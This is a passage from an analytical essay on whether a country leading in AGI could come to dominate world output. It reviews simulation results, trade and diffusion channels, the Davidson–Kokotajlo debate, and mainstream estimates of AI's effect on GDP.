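| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Averting a gap here means only that the leader doesn't reach a hundredfold lead by year 20. When strong denial didn't avert the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it.

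Sytsma attributes the difference to where the policies act. If better AI directly produces better AI, restricting hardware and deployment leaves the main source of divergence in place. That reasoning is sound, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the assumed strength of the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, which pushes only 12% of the values between 0 and 0.50 below zero, and it averts 11.5% of the gaps. The weak and medium versions would push 4% and 8% of the values below zero and avert 3.0% and 6.2% of the gaps. A policy that cut λx by 0.2 might avert far more gaps, but the model doesn't indicate how large a cut real export controls could achieve.

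The results without self-reinforcement come from only about 80 runs. They also fit poorly with the definition of a decisive economic advantage. If strong denial prevents more than nine in ten hundredfold gaps even after the leader has become five times as rich, then in most of those cases the follower had a policy that could restrain the leader. The simulations identify leads that would keep growing if no one interfered, which is a weaker condition than being impossible to stop.

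Another conclusion, that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, fits the results when technology is self-reinforcing. In that case, strong denial averts about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it begins early and far fewer if it begins later. When technology is not self-reinforcing, force matters a great deal, since going from weak to strong denial raises the share averted from 30.1% to 92.8%. Strong denial then works about equally well across a range of early starting points.

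A real follower would need to control something the leader couldn't do without. Export controls on chips are usually imposed by the country that is ahead, and a follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person might control few essential supplies. It could still have an ally that controls one, such as the home country of a company like ASML, but the model doesn't include allies.

The follower would also have to work out whether its gap with the leader would last, close or widen. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) models poorer countries that automate the same tasks as the richest ones, but ten years later. With a takeoff lasting 15 years, the delay alone leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would have been with immediate adoption. After the takeoff, the gap stays constant if growth remains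 high everywhere. It closes if the boost to growth fades in the richest countries or if poorer countries begin to grow faster, and it widens rapidly if growth keeps accelerating.

A fivefold gap could therefore be the start of runaway dominance or a lag that will close on its own. Sytsma recommends watching the feedback more than the gap, by measuring how fast deployment grows, how much income goes into hardware and how much AI improves through use. This is sensible, but the model has no historical data for the last of these.

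### How strong the feedback would be

Most of the hundredfold gaps depend on a positive λx. Sytsma derives its upper limit of 0.50 from Eth and Davidson (2025), who argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI able to do all AI research could keep speeding up its own progress on a fixed stock of chips. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which suggests that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They also point to two obstacles: limited computing power restricts how many experiments researchers can run, and training a new system can take months.

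The derivation starts from software progress that doubles effective computing power every six months, or about 1.4 logarithmic units a year. Automating the research makes this four times as fast, which adds 4.2 units a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this increase matters for the wider economy's technology and that a quarter of the resulting advantage stays with the leader. The result is about 0.53, rounded down to 0.50.

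But 0.53 is how much the technology gap would widen each year, whereas the equation multiplies λx by the size of the gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, which means the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Below that, the equation gives less than the estimate. At a gap of 4, a λx of 0.50 widens the gap by 2 units a year, almost four times the estimate. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated AI research, and the simulations hold λx constant for 20 years. If a follower automated its own research after five years, it would get the same boost, and much of the case for a positive λx would disappear.

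These choices matter more because the model measures the technology gap in logarithms. In a diverging run of Sytsma's model, the logarithmic gap grows exponentially, so the growth differential keeps rising. If the gap starts at 0.5, or 65%, and grows only through a λx of 0.2, the leader's technology is a hundred times as good as the follower's after 11 years and about 700 billion times as good after 20. The 20-year figure is meaningless as a prediction. For the simulation counts to be valid, the model only has to hold up to a hundredfold gap, but even that requires the feedback to stay equally strong as the gap grows from 65% to 9,900%.

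Sytsma acknowledges that the follower's catch-up might strengthen as the gap widens. The follower would have more to copy and could skip the leader's mistakes. If catch-up strengthened enough, fewer leads would compound, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite gap.

Historical evidence doesn't clearly support that correction. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares two equations for how countries catch up in productivity. In the exponential version, the boost from copying is proportional to the ratio of the leader's technology level to the follower's, minus one. The boost rises without limit as the gap widens, so every follower eventually grows as fast as the leader. In the logistic version, the boost approaches a ceiling, perhaps because very distant technology is hard to adopt, so a weak follower can fall behind forever. The table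 compares these with the equation in Sytsma's model, using a coefficient of 0.15 for all three.

| Leader's technology relative to follower's | Yearly catch-up, Sytsma's model | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 10 times | 0.35 | 1.35 | 0.135 |
| 100 times | 0.69 | 14.9 | 0.149 |

Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favour the logistic version. Benhabib and Spiegel estimate that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with American productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. If there is also a limit to how fast AI powers can catch up by copying, a large enough lead could keep growing even with parameter values that make it fade in Sytsma's model.

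By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the estimated schooling threshold, and no likely follower in AI resembles them. But the threshold depends on how fast the leader innovates, so a country that could keep up with American growth in the twentieth century might not keep up with a leader growing ten times as fast. A commenter on the Forethought essay similarly argues that spying, leaks and the spread of ideas happen at a human pace, so they wouldn't speed up a hundredfold even if the leader's progress did.

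The assumed speed of copying matters as much as its form. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower to study agreements to pause AI development. In its model, copying closes about 11% of the remaining capability gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. That monthly rate is roughly four times the fastest in Sytsma's simulations. In the development-flywheel case with scarce hardware, it would raise the force against the lead from 0.02 to 0.13, above the loop's strength of 0.09, so the lead would fade. However, Gan assumed the rate rather than measuring it, choosing it to fit a scenario in which a follower six months behind takes a year to catch a leader that has stopped. The rate also describes frontier AI, and technology across a whole economy may spread more slowly.

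### People, trade and allies

The main model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers, so more AI always means proportionately more labour. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a lead can still compound. While people do a large share of the work, deploying AI adds less to output, which slows the feedback loops that depend on deployment. Once AI does most of the work, the economy behaves much as it does in the main model.

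That last step requires AI to substitute fairly easily for people. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, meaning that human work remains essential and hard to replace, adding AI raises effective labour only up to a ceiling set by the number of people. A leader with a thousand times the follower's AI workforce might then gain little from that advantage.

Population also matters because the model measures income per person and ignores population size. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if its income per person were a hundred times everyone else's, it would produce about 80% of world output. At the same ratio, China, with about 17% of the population, would produce about 95%, and a country of ten million people would produce about 11%. A small country could therefore have a decisive economic advantage over every other country and still fall well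 short of outgrowing the world.

The contests also start from equal incomes, whereas American output per person is already about six times China's at market exchange rates and about three times at purchasing power parity. The model's fivefold trigger would therefore have to apply only to the part of the gap that AI had opened.

Unlike in Davidson's argument, the leader's share of world output has no effect. An economy's growth doesn't depend on the total size of its market or the number of researchers it can support. Hardware investment depends on income per person, so a small, rich country would build up its hardware advantage as quickly as a large one, even if it had far too little money for its own chip industry.

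The model represents trade only through the rates at which gaps close. It has no imports or exports, so it can't show the leader selling AI services to the follower, or the follower supplying parts that the leader needs. Sytsma notes that if the leader exported goods made with AI, both sides might benefit, and the follower might then have less reason to develop its own industry. The follower's income would rise while it became more dependent on the leader.

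With only two economies, there are also no third countries to buy from both sides, pass on technology or form the larger trading blocs that matter so much in Davidson's argument.

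## The view that AI gains spread to rivals and trading partners

Companies in the leading country would want to sell the best AI abroad, where most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are, and other countries would buy it. If output in those countries then rose about as fast as in the leading country, the gap in growth rates would stay small, however far ahead the leader's laboratories were.

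### How technology would leave the leading country

Ordinary sales of AI to foreign companies would spread the benefits fastest. A company that rents the leader's AI doesn't need to know how to build it, just as an airline doesn't need to know how to build a jet engine. The company can use the AI to design products, run warehouses or direct robots, and its home economy grows as a result, but the company depends on a supplier that could cut it off.

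Other channels would let followers build the technology themselves. Developers usually sell access to a model through an API, which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. In a process called distillation, a rival can send many requests, record the model's answers and the steps it took, and train its own model to imitate them. Davidson's Forethought essay lists distillation among several leaks that a government would struggle to stop.

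Rivals can also learn from physical products, such as robots and chips, by taking them apart, and Davidson thinks it unrealistic to keep every copy from them. However, a dismantled product reveals little about how to manufacture it. Very few companies can make advanced chips, even though anyone with enough money can examine one.

Even an announcement can help followers. When OpenAI presented its o1 reasoning model in 2024, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power for each answer. Davidson thinks this made it much easier for others to build similar systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek later built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. Followers could also get secrets through spying and hacking, though Davidson suspects that sales and publications matter more.

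Foreigners can also gain without copying anything, if they own assets or have skills that become more valuable as AI improves, which economists call complementary inputs. A mine, a port or a team of experienced machinists might earn more once cheap AI can plan the work around them, and that income would go to their owners and workers.

### The German factory

Davidson combines several of these channels in an example where the United States leads in AGI and has an enormous supply of cognitive labour. To produce anything physical, that labour needs human hands, machines and materials, and most of these are in other countries. American AI systems therefore instruct workers in Germany on how to use their existing factories to build better robots. The robots stay in Germany and build the next generation there, and the same happens in every other industrial country. Davidson tentatively expects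 most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if its lead in AI is large.

How the gains are divided depends on how many companies sell the AI. Even with the factory in Germany, a single American seller could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the extra value. If several companies sold equally good AI, they would undercut one another, and the German companies might keep most of that value.

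A simple calculation shows how much the number of sellers could matter. Suppose the United States starts with a share s of world output, and AI multiplies what every factory in the world can produce by G. American AI companies capture a fraction m of the gain at foreign factories. A German company's payments for American AI count as German imports and American exports, so they add to American GDP. Ignoring the cost of running the AI, the American share of world GDP becomes

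s + (1 − s) × m × (1 − 1/G).

With s at 25% and a tenfold rise in production, the results are as follows.

| Fraction of foreign gains captured by AI sellers | US share of world GDP | US share of factory output |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (strong competition) | 28% | 25% |
| 50% | 59% | 25% |
| 100% (perfect monopoly) | 93% | 25% |

A perfect monopoly would raise the United States' share of world GDP above 90% but leave its share of physical output unchanged. The country would therefore be dominant when measured by GDP, but not when measured by industrial strength.

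No real seller could capture the whole gain, because it would have to know the most each customer would pay and have customers with no alternative. Davidson points out that the lithography monopolist ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with the next one. Governments could also tax whatever companies produced within their borders.

American companies might get around this by buying the factories. Davidson raises the possibility that they could eventually own most of the world's physical capital. Profits from an American-owned plant in Germany belong to Americans, but the plant's output counts towards German GDP. Ownership would therefore concentrate income more than output, at least as long as the host country respected the owners' property rights.

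Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, doubts that competition between sellers would protect the Germans. In a 2025 exchange with Davidson, he argued that superintelligent systems would be clever enough to coordinate and keep most of the surplus. He compared the situation to 1500, when most of the world's labour and raw materials lay outside Europe. Several European powers competed for them, but other continents did not end up with most of the gains.

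The colonial comparison is a poor guide to peaceful growth, because European powers relied heavily on force. The point about coordination is more troubling, because three or four sellers can often keep prices high without any superintelligence. The table suggests that the United States could pass half of world GDP if such sellers captured even 40% of the foreign gains.

### What countries without frontier AI could sell

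The German factory would need to be worth using. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes one that might be. An AI proposes a better way to make a component, the staff change the production line, and sensors record how well the change works. The results go back to the AI, which proposes another improvement. This requires adaptable machinery, good sensors and workers skilled enough to carry out unfamiliar instructions. Leicht thinks such a factory could be almost as hard to build as the AI itself. If he is right, a country with many of these factories would own a scarce input.

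The same reasoning applies to other industries. An AI company that promises to cure cancer still has to test its drugs on patients and find somewhere to manufacture them. Industrial companies have decades of production data that no AI developer has. European, Japanese and South Korean companies also supply equipment and memory chips that the American AI industry can't easily replace.

A country with none of these could offer sites for data centres. Leicht suggests that a government able to get a gigawatt of capacity running within one to two years could ask in return for access to the newest models on the same terms as American customers. He prefers deals with the AI companies to deals with Washington, partly because the companies would then have a reason to lobby against restrictions that would force them to break their contracts. He knows of no existing data-centre agreement that includes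 such a guarantee of access.

People would still pay for things that have little to do with AI, such as holidays, live music and handmade goods. Leicht warns against relying on these, since tourism rarely exceeds 10% of GDP even in countries famous for it. He puts more hope in comparative advantage. An AI company with limited computing power might earn more by using it for new inventions than by replacing a routine service business in Germany, and the German business would survive because nobody had automated it yet. That protection would weaken as computing power became cheaper.

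Leicht doesn't think these sales would keep countries equal. He expects most countries without their own frontier AI to bear its risks and receive few of its benefits unless they act soon. They might also sell their best assets too early. If an investor offers a few billion for an industrial company that seems to be worth a few hundred million, the owners will probably accept, and they may never learn what it would have been worth after AGI. So he wants governments to screen foreign purchases of such companies. A plant that can't work with AI is an even weaker asset, because an American company could find it easier to build a new one at home.

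Even a successful supplier would have a lopsided relationship with the United States, which could cut off a country's AI with much less harm to itself than the country could cause by withholding its machinery. Leicht thinks Europeans could become richer in absolute terms while falling further behind each year. His interview supports the claim that trade spreads gains from AI, but gives much less support to the claim that trade would keep countries' shares of output steady.

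### Adoption and invention in earlier technologies

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that economic power has tended to shift towards countries that adopted new technology widely, even when other countries led in inventing it. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can raise productivity in almost every industry. Many accounts of great-power competition instead emphasise a few leading industries and the profits of the country that dominates them.

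The book's argument rests partly on the cases of Germany and Japan. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States became the world's leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers. A century later, American policymakers feared that Japan's strength in semiconductors and consumer electronics would make it the leading economy (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Japan did not overtake the United States, which was quicker to spread computing through the rest of its economy.

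Ding gives another example in *China vs. USA* (2026), a South China Morning Post interview about AI. He considers the Soviet Union a leader in electrical innovation, but says that by 1970 the United States had spread electricity more widely than any other country. American productivity began to benefit only about four decades after the first dynamo, because the gains depended on further inventions such as the steam turbine.

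He therefore distinguishes a country's capacity to innovate, seen in its research spending, elite universities and famous AI companies, from its capacity to diffuse. Diffusion means getting a breakthrough into a small business in Iowa or in Qinghai, an inland Chinese province. It depends largely on how many ordinary engineers can adapt the technology to a particular business. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding judged the United States better placed than China to train and spread such engineers. In the 2026 interview, he says the Trump administration has done this advantage more harm than good.

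In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding applies the argument to AGI. He thinks American security officials are preparing for a short race that the first country to build AGI wins, when they should be preparing for a long one in which AI spreads through each economy over decades. In testimony to the US Senate, Ding (2023) said the argument is about whether a country can sustain faster growth than its rivals, and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

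The historical record gives good reason to doubt that inventing AGI first would be enough for a country to outgrow the rest of the world. It gives less reason to expect countries to grow equally, because in Ding's account the country that best adopts a new technology pulls ahead. Those leads took decades to build, and no leading country came near producing 90% of world output. But a country that both invented AGI and adopted it fastest would have both advantages, and Ding has rated the United States highly on adoption.

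AGI might also remove the bottleneck that slowed adoption. Electrification was slow because engineers had to learn how to redesign factories. An AI that can do nearly all human work could redesign the factory, write the software and train the staff. Adoption might then take years instead of decades in any country that could buy the AI, and a shortage of engineers would matter less. Countries without access could fall behind much faster than any did in Ding's cases.

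### Whether copying could keep pace

Kokotajlo's main objection, which he first made in 2019, is that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as the rest of the world because people would still be doing them. He imagined a future resembling the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. In a world moving ten times as fast, a four-year delay would be like falling 40 years behind.

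Kokotajlo's 2019 argument included a simple model of research. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it makes discoveries, and it can use every public idea plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore makes discoveries and adds to its secrets fastest. Kokotajlo concluded that a leader could keep extending its lead even if the rest of the world together discovered more.

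He later withdrew this part of the argument because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If public research then speeds up and the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas. The lead in time would therefore shrink as progress accelerated if the leader got most of its ideas from public research.

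The leader's relative advantage in output depends on how the copying lag compares with the economy's doubling time. Suppose the follower matches everything the leader does after some delay. If the economy doubles every three years and the delay is one year, the leader stays 26% ahead. If the doubling time falls to a month and the delay is still a year, the leader becomes 4,096 times as large as the follower, as in Shulman's example. But if the delay shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, to about ten days, the leader is again only 26% ahead, so superexponential growth would not widen the relative gap.

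In the 2025 exchange, Kokotajlo argued that the delay would not shrink enough. If the leader's technology advances at 100 times the normal pace, foreign engineers who buy one of its products still need months or years to work out how to make it, and by then the product is obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because once AI systems do the research, few or no people need to know the secrets and a foreign agent can't get hired as a researcher. The leader could also keep its best AI and sell only the second-best.

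Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because a copier starts with a finished product and other clues. Faster growth would also bring new products to foreign markets sooner. He agreed that spying would decline, but thought it accounted for only a small part of diffusion.

The two had made different assumptions about what AI the follower countries would have. Davidson assumed that Germany would have powerful AI, either bought from American companies or supplied by China. Kokotajlo assumed that nobody outside the leading country would have anything comparable for months or years. He accepted that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if both sides had equally good AI, but he expected it to speed up far less than invention if the followers' AI was six months out of date.

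Davidson conceded that reverse engineering with Chinese AI might be too slow to help Germany during a rapid intelligence explosion. He estimated that a six-month lead could then be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much more capable and thinking four times as fast. Germany's ability to use American AI instead would depend on who sold it. Competing sellers would let German companies use their systems to imitate American products, but a single company that had developed those products itself would have a strong incentive to forbid this.

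But Davidson expects an intelligence explosion based on better software to run out eventually, after which followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. Factories and robots take longer to multiply than software takes to copy. If the industrial explosion still had many years to run by then, followers could join it before most of the growth had happened. Leicht similarly argues that, in the near future, discovering a new material a few months before rivals would matter little if it took 24 months to get any product off the production line.

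Kokotajlo replied that the intelligence explosion and the industrial explosion would overlap. He said that by the time followers had good AI, the leader might already have more than half of the capital useful for further growth, and could stop trading with them and outgrow them.

Whether the leader could outgrow the rest of the world before its AI gains spread depends heavily on how fast it can double its physical capital. Suppose the leader has 25% of the world's productive capital, everyone else's stays constant, and followers get equivalent AI after six months. To hold half of the world's capital by then, the leader would have to triple its own, doubling it in less than four months. If its capital doubles once a year, roughly the pace Davidson expects soon after AGI, its share rises only to 32%. A small country starting with 0.5% would have to double its capital about every 24 days to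 reach half in the same six months.

Kokotajlo thinks even a small country that led in AGI might outgrow the rest of the world. He puts the chance that superintelligent AI could develop something like self-replicating nanobots in under three months at between 5% and 50%. Without such a breakthrough, a lead of only a few months looks too short. A lead of several years could be enough, and so could a shorter one if the leader used it to sabotage its rivals' AI. Davidson considered the possibility of sabotage one of Kokotajlo's strongest points.

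### Giving up sales to protect a lead

A country that tried to outgrow the world by withholding its technology would have to stop thousands of private companies from selling it abroad. Each company would gain from its own exports, while the whole economy would share the damage to the country's relative position. Davidson therefore expects competition inside the United States to spread its technology abroad unless the government intervenes.

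Extending the German-factory calculation can show what intervention would cost. Suppose world output starts at 100, with 25 in the United States and 75 elsewhere, and AI again raises production tenfold wherever companies can use it.

| Policy | US output | Output elsewhere | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing US companies sell AI abroad and capture 5% of the gains | 284 | 716 | 28% |
| US blocks AI sales, and no rival sells AI | 250 | 75 | 77% |
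| US blocks AI sales, and a rival's AI raises production fivefold elsewhere | 250 | 375 | 40% |

In the second case, the United States gives up 12% of its output, but its share almost triples because the embargo keeps everyone else poor. The figures assume that American factories could achieve the tenfold rise without foreign parts, which is unlikely at first. In the third case, a Chinese competitor undoes much of the embargo's effect and takes customers from American companies. A perfect monopoly would reverse the incentives, because blocking sales would then reduce American output by 73% and lower the country's share from 93% to 77%.

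Companies would impose some restrictions on their own. An AI developer gains from selling to a German carmaker, but loses if a customer uses its AI to build a competing model. Leicht says Anthropic has already limited the use of its Fable model for research on frontier AI. He also points out that fast followers have benefited from seeing which capabilities the leaders were working on and what their models could do. If the leaders reveal less, the gap in AI could widen. But these commercial restrictions would be aimed at rival AI developers, and wouldn't stop the carmaker from using AI to build better robots.

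To stop the gains from spreading, a government would have to be willing to forbid profitable trade, even with friendly democracies. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading, but people smuggled out the plans and expertise. Davidson thinks many Americans would also object on principle to making the whole world poorer, including themselves, for the sake of dominance. The small group in his coup scenario could ignore such objections.

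A bloc of allies would face less resistance at home, since it could justify the restrictions on national security grounds and its members could keep trading with each other. A single company could coordinate most easily, because it could refuse any sale that helped a future rival without persuading competitors to do the same.

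## The view that AI adds too little growth to reorder world output

If AI makes the leading economy only a few per cent larger, it hardly matters how fast the technology spreads to other countries, because the gain is small whether or not they share it. Most published estimates are about this size. They treat AI as a tool that helps people with part of their work, and usually describe a one-off rise in output over about a decade.

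### Counting tasks and cost savings

One of the lowest estimates comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he divides the economy's work into tasks and multiplies the fraction that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He bases this on a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small saving in one activity raises overall productivity in proportion to that activity's weight in the economy. For example, if AI made 5% of all work, by value, 14% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.7%.

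Acemoglu takes both numbers from existing research and finds that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, would rise by at most 0.66% over ten years. GDP would rise by more, between 0.9% and 1.6%, because higher productivity also encourages investment. He suspects that even 0.66% is too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, and AI may save less on work where success depends on context and is hard to measure.

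If AI halved the cost of half of all work, the same calculation would give a productivity gain of 25%, although the theorem is meant for small changes and would understate one this big. But the method leaves out the possibility that AI systems become additional workers or speed up research, so whatever numbers are used, it can't produce the self-reinforcing growth in Davidson's argument.

### What the estimates would do to output shares

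In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers collected nine estimates of AI's effect on GDP. Acemoglu's is at the bottom, close to the Penn Wharton Budget Model's 1.5% over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7% and the consultancy PwC up to 15%, both over ten years. The highest estimate for the level of GDP, a rise of 20% to 45% over ten years, comes from a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Aldasoro and colleagues, which assumes that AI affects every sector to some degree.

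Most estimates published later in 2026 are in the lower part of this range. Oxford Economics, a forecasting company, expects generative AI to raise American productivity by about 3.5% over the next decade and 4.5% in the long run. It says other published long-run estimates range from about 1% to more than 12%.

The table shows what would happen to an economy with 25% of world output if it made each gain and the rest of the world got nothing from AI.

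| Estimate | Gain | Resulting share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9% to 1.6% | 25.2% to 25.3% |
| Oxford Economics | 3.5% | 25.7% |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 26.3% |
| PwC (upper end) | 15% | 27.7% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20% to 45% | 28.6% to 32.6% |

Even the largest gain would leave two-thirds of world output outside the leading country. The assumption that nobody else benefits also strongly favors the leader. Goldman Sachs and PwC made their estimates for the whole world, and if every country gained 7%, their shares of world output wouldn't change.

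Differences in how quickly countries adopt AI would also have a small effect. The OECD's *Foundations for Growth and Competitiveness 2026* gives separate estimates for slow, medium and fast adoption in seven high-income economies, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026). Earlier OECD work estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years in countries highly exposed to it. If the United States gained the most in that range and every other country the least, the American share of world output would rise from 25% to 26.7% in a decade.

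The Council's table also includes a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson. Its figure of 45% or more is a yearly growth rate, and applies if machines can do everything people do. A country with 25% of world output that grew 45% a year while everyone else grew 3% would have 91% after ten years. If it instead grew 3% a year like everyone else, with a one-time gain of 45% over the decade, it would have only 32.6%.

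### Whether a second Great Divergence has begun

The Council asks whether AI will make countries' economies diverge as the Industrial Revolution did, but doesn't forecast their future shares of world output. It notes that AGI could bring explosive growth, but otherwise concentrates on specialised AI that can do some human tasks. Its paper also argues for the Trump administration's AI policies, so the Council has a reason to emphasise American leadership.

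A small difference in growth rates can produce a divergence as large as the first one if it lasts long enough. Britain's GDP per person was about five times Mali's in 1800, according to Coefficient Giving, and is about 25 times Mali's today. To widen the gap that much, British incomes had to grow only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Mali's, but for more than two centuries.

Since new technology is slow to show up in productivity statistics, the Council looks at investment, the performance of AI models and how widely people use them. The United States comes first on most of these indicators, China second and the European Union third. But the American lead is much larger in investment than in performance. In 2024, private AI investment was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although Chinese public spending, estimated at $56 billion in 2025, makes up some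 of the difference. Seven countries have a model among the world's top 200, and the last of them, Israel, is only 11 months behind the United States.

Use of AI is spread even more widely. The United States accounts for 19% of visits to ChatGPT, less than its share of world GDP at market exchange rates. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all use of generative AI in 2024 and low-income countries for less than 1%, partly because many people there lack electricity. If AI raises output mainly by making its users more productive, as in Acemoglu's method, these figures point to the poorest countries falling behind but give little sign of one rich country pulling away from the others.

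The Council argues that recent investment seems to rule out the lowest estimates in its table, because spending on AI added to American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because building a data centre adds to GDP during construction whether or not the AI inside later makes anyone more productive. Acemoglu's estimate is mainly about those later productivity gains, which the Council itself says the 1.3% doesn't include.

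### How equal access could still favour rich countries

The previous section's argument about trade and copying assumed that followers who could use the leader's technology would gain about as much from it as the leader did. But in the model in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), a rich and a poor region get the same improvement in AI at the same time, and the rich region gains more.

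The model has one rich region and one poor one, with output per person 15 times as high in the rich region. Both use labour, ordinary capital and "robots", a term that covers AI and other machines able to replace workers. In the basic version, the regions differ only in their general level of productivity. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily robots can replace people. If w is the wage in each region, then

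(robots per worker in the rich region) / (robots per worker in the poor region) = (w_rich / w_poor)^σ.

Robots save more money where workers are expensive, so the rich region uses more of them per worker. If its wages are ten times as high, it uses ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1 and a thousand times as many when σ is 3. The rich region therefore gains more when robots improve.

Alonso and colleagues then double the productivity of robots in both regions. When σ is 1, output rises by the same percentage in each. When σ is 3, output per person eventually rises by about 39% in the rich region and much less in the poor one. If robots can replace only unskilled workers, the rich region's gain falls to about 23%. The Council's table gives a range of 4.7% to 19.5% for the version Alonso and colleagues published in 2022.

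The poor region's GDP can also fall for a time, because investors move money to the rich region, where robots now earn high returns, and the poor region has less to invest at home. But it ends up owning some of the rich region's robots, and the income from them pays for higher consumption later. The poor region may also lose export income, possibly permanently, if it specialises in goods made by unskilled workers and robots make those goods cheaper.

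This is a good argument that access to AI wouldn't be enough to keep poor countries from falling behind, but it is less relevant to whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. A 39% gain for an economy with 25% of world output would raise its share to 31.7% even if the rest of the world gained nothing, and in the model, all high-wage countries get the advantage. China also isn't much like the model's poor region. Middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5% in 2010 to almost 24% in 2016, largely because of Chinese purchases.

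### Tools against agents

The estimates above assume that people remain essential to production. In the 2025 RAND study *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma compares that assumption with its opposite. In "Tool World", AI makes human researchers more productive but can't work by itself, so the size of the population still limits growth. In "Agent World", AI systems can completely replace people in ordinary work and research, and a country can add more of them by buying computing power.

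Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of each version of the economy, covering 2025 to 2045, and drew the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. For example, an agent could do the work of one to ten people, and investment in computing hardware could range from 0.3% to 10% of GDP.

| | Average yearly growth (mean) | Average yearly growth (median) |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
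| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

In Tool World, the economy is only about 3% larger by 2045 than it would be without AI, which is close to the mainstream view. Annual growth in Agent World is 3.8 percentage points higher than in Tool World on average, with a median difference of 2.6 points.

Both versions describe the same advanced economy, and Sytsma didn't model a second country, trade or the spread of technology. As a thought experiment, though, suppose one country with 25% of world output had agents, all others had only tools, and the 3.8 points were the gap between their growth rates. Under the share formula given earlier, the country would need ln 3 / 0.038, or about 29 years, to reach half of world output, and about 87 years to reach 90%. At the median difference, reaching half would take 42 years. Other countries could acquire their own agents during those decades.

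Aldasoro and colleagues' upper estimate, 45% over ten years, also comes to about 3.8% a year. So the top of the mainstream range and the average result for fully autonomous AI imply about the same growth rate. At that rate, a country could become far more important in a generation, but it wouldn't come close to producing nearly all of the world's output.

Results varied widely around the average, however. In about 2% of the runs, Tool World grew slightly faster, because agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. In others, Agent World grew more than ten percentage points a year faster. Where agents made up at least 90% of all researchers, the yearly difference reached 25 points or more by 2045. A country that kept growing 25 points a year faster than the rest of the world would go from 25% to 90% of world output in about 13 years.

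The result depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing power could run. Sytsma let this number vary a thousandfold because nobody knows what it will be. A narrower range near either end would have given an average very different from 3.8 points. Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe, that they replace people perfectly and that the economy adjusts without disruption, all of which favour Agent World.

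### How far AI has moved since the estimates

The main reply to the low estimates is that they assume AI's abilities will stay near where they were when economists made the estimates. Acemoglu's calculation relies on research from 2024 or earlier into which tasks AI could do and how much it saved. At that time, the best models could reliably complete only software tasks that took a person a few minutes. The Council's chart of progress shows that by late 2025 a model had an even chance of completing a task that would take a person nearly five hours. The Council still wrote in January 2026 that AI agents couldn't carry out substantive projects by themselves. As of December 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

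The cost of a given level of AI performance is also falling, by at least ninefold a year according to the Council. This matters for Acemoglu's method because businesses automate a task only if the machine is cheaper than the worker, so falling prices make more tasks worth automating. A calculation with today's models and prices would almost certainly give more than 0.66%.

How much more AI adds to growth depends on whether businesses change how they work. In September 2025, only about 10% of American firms used AI to produce goods and services, although many more paid for a subscription. Oxford Economics still finds little conclusive evidence of a broad rise in productivity, and thinks many firms need to redesign their work before they benefit. Better models could speed this up, but so far AI's abilities have grown much faster than its measured effect on output.

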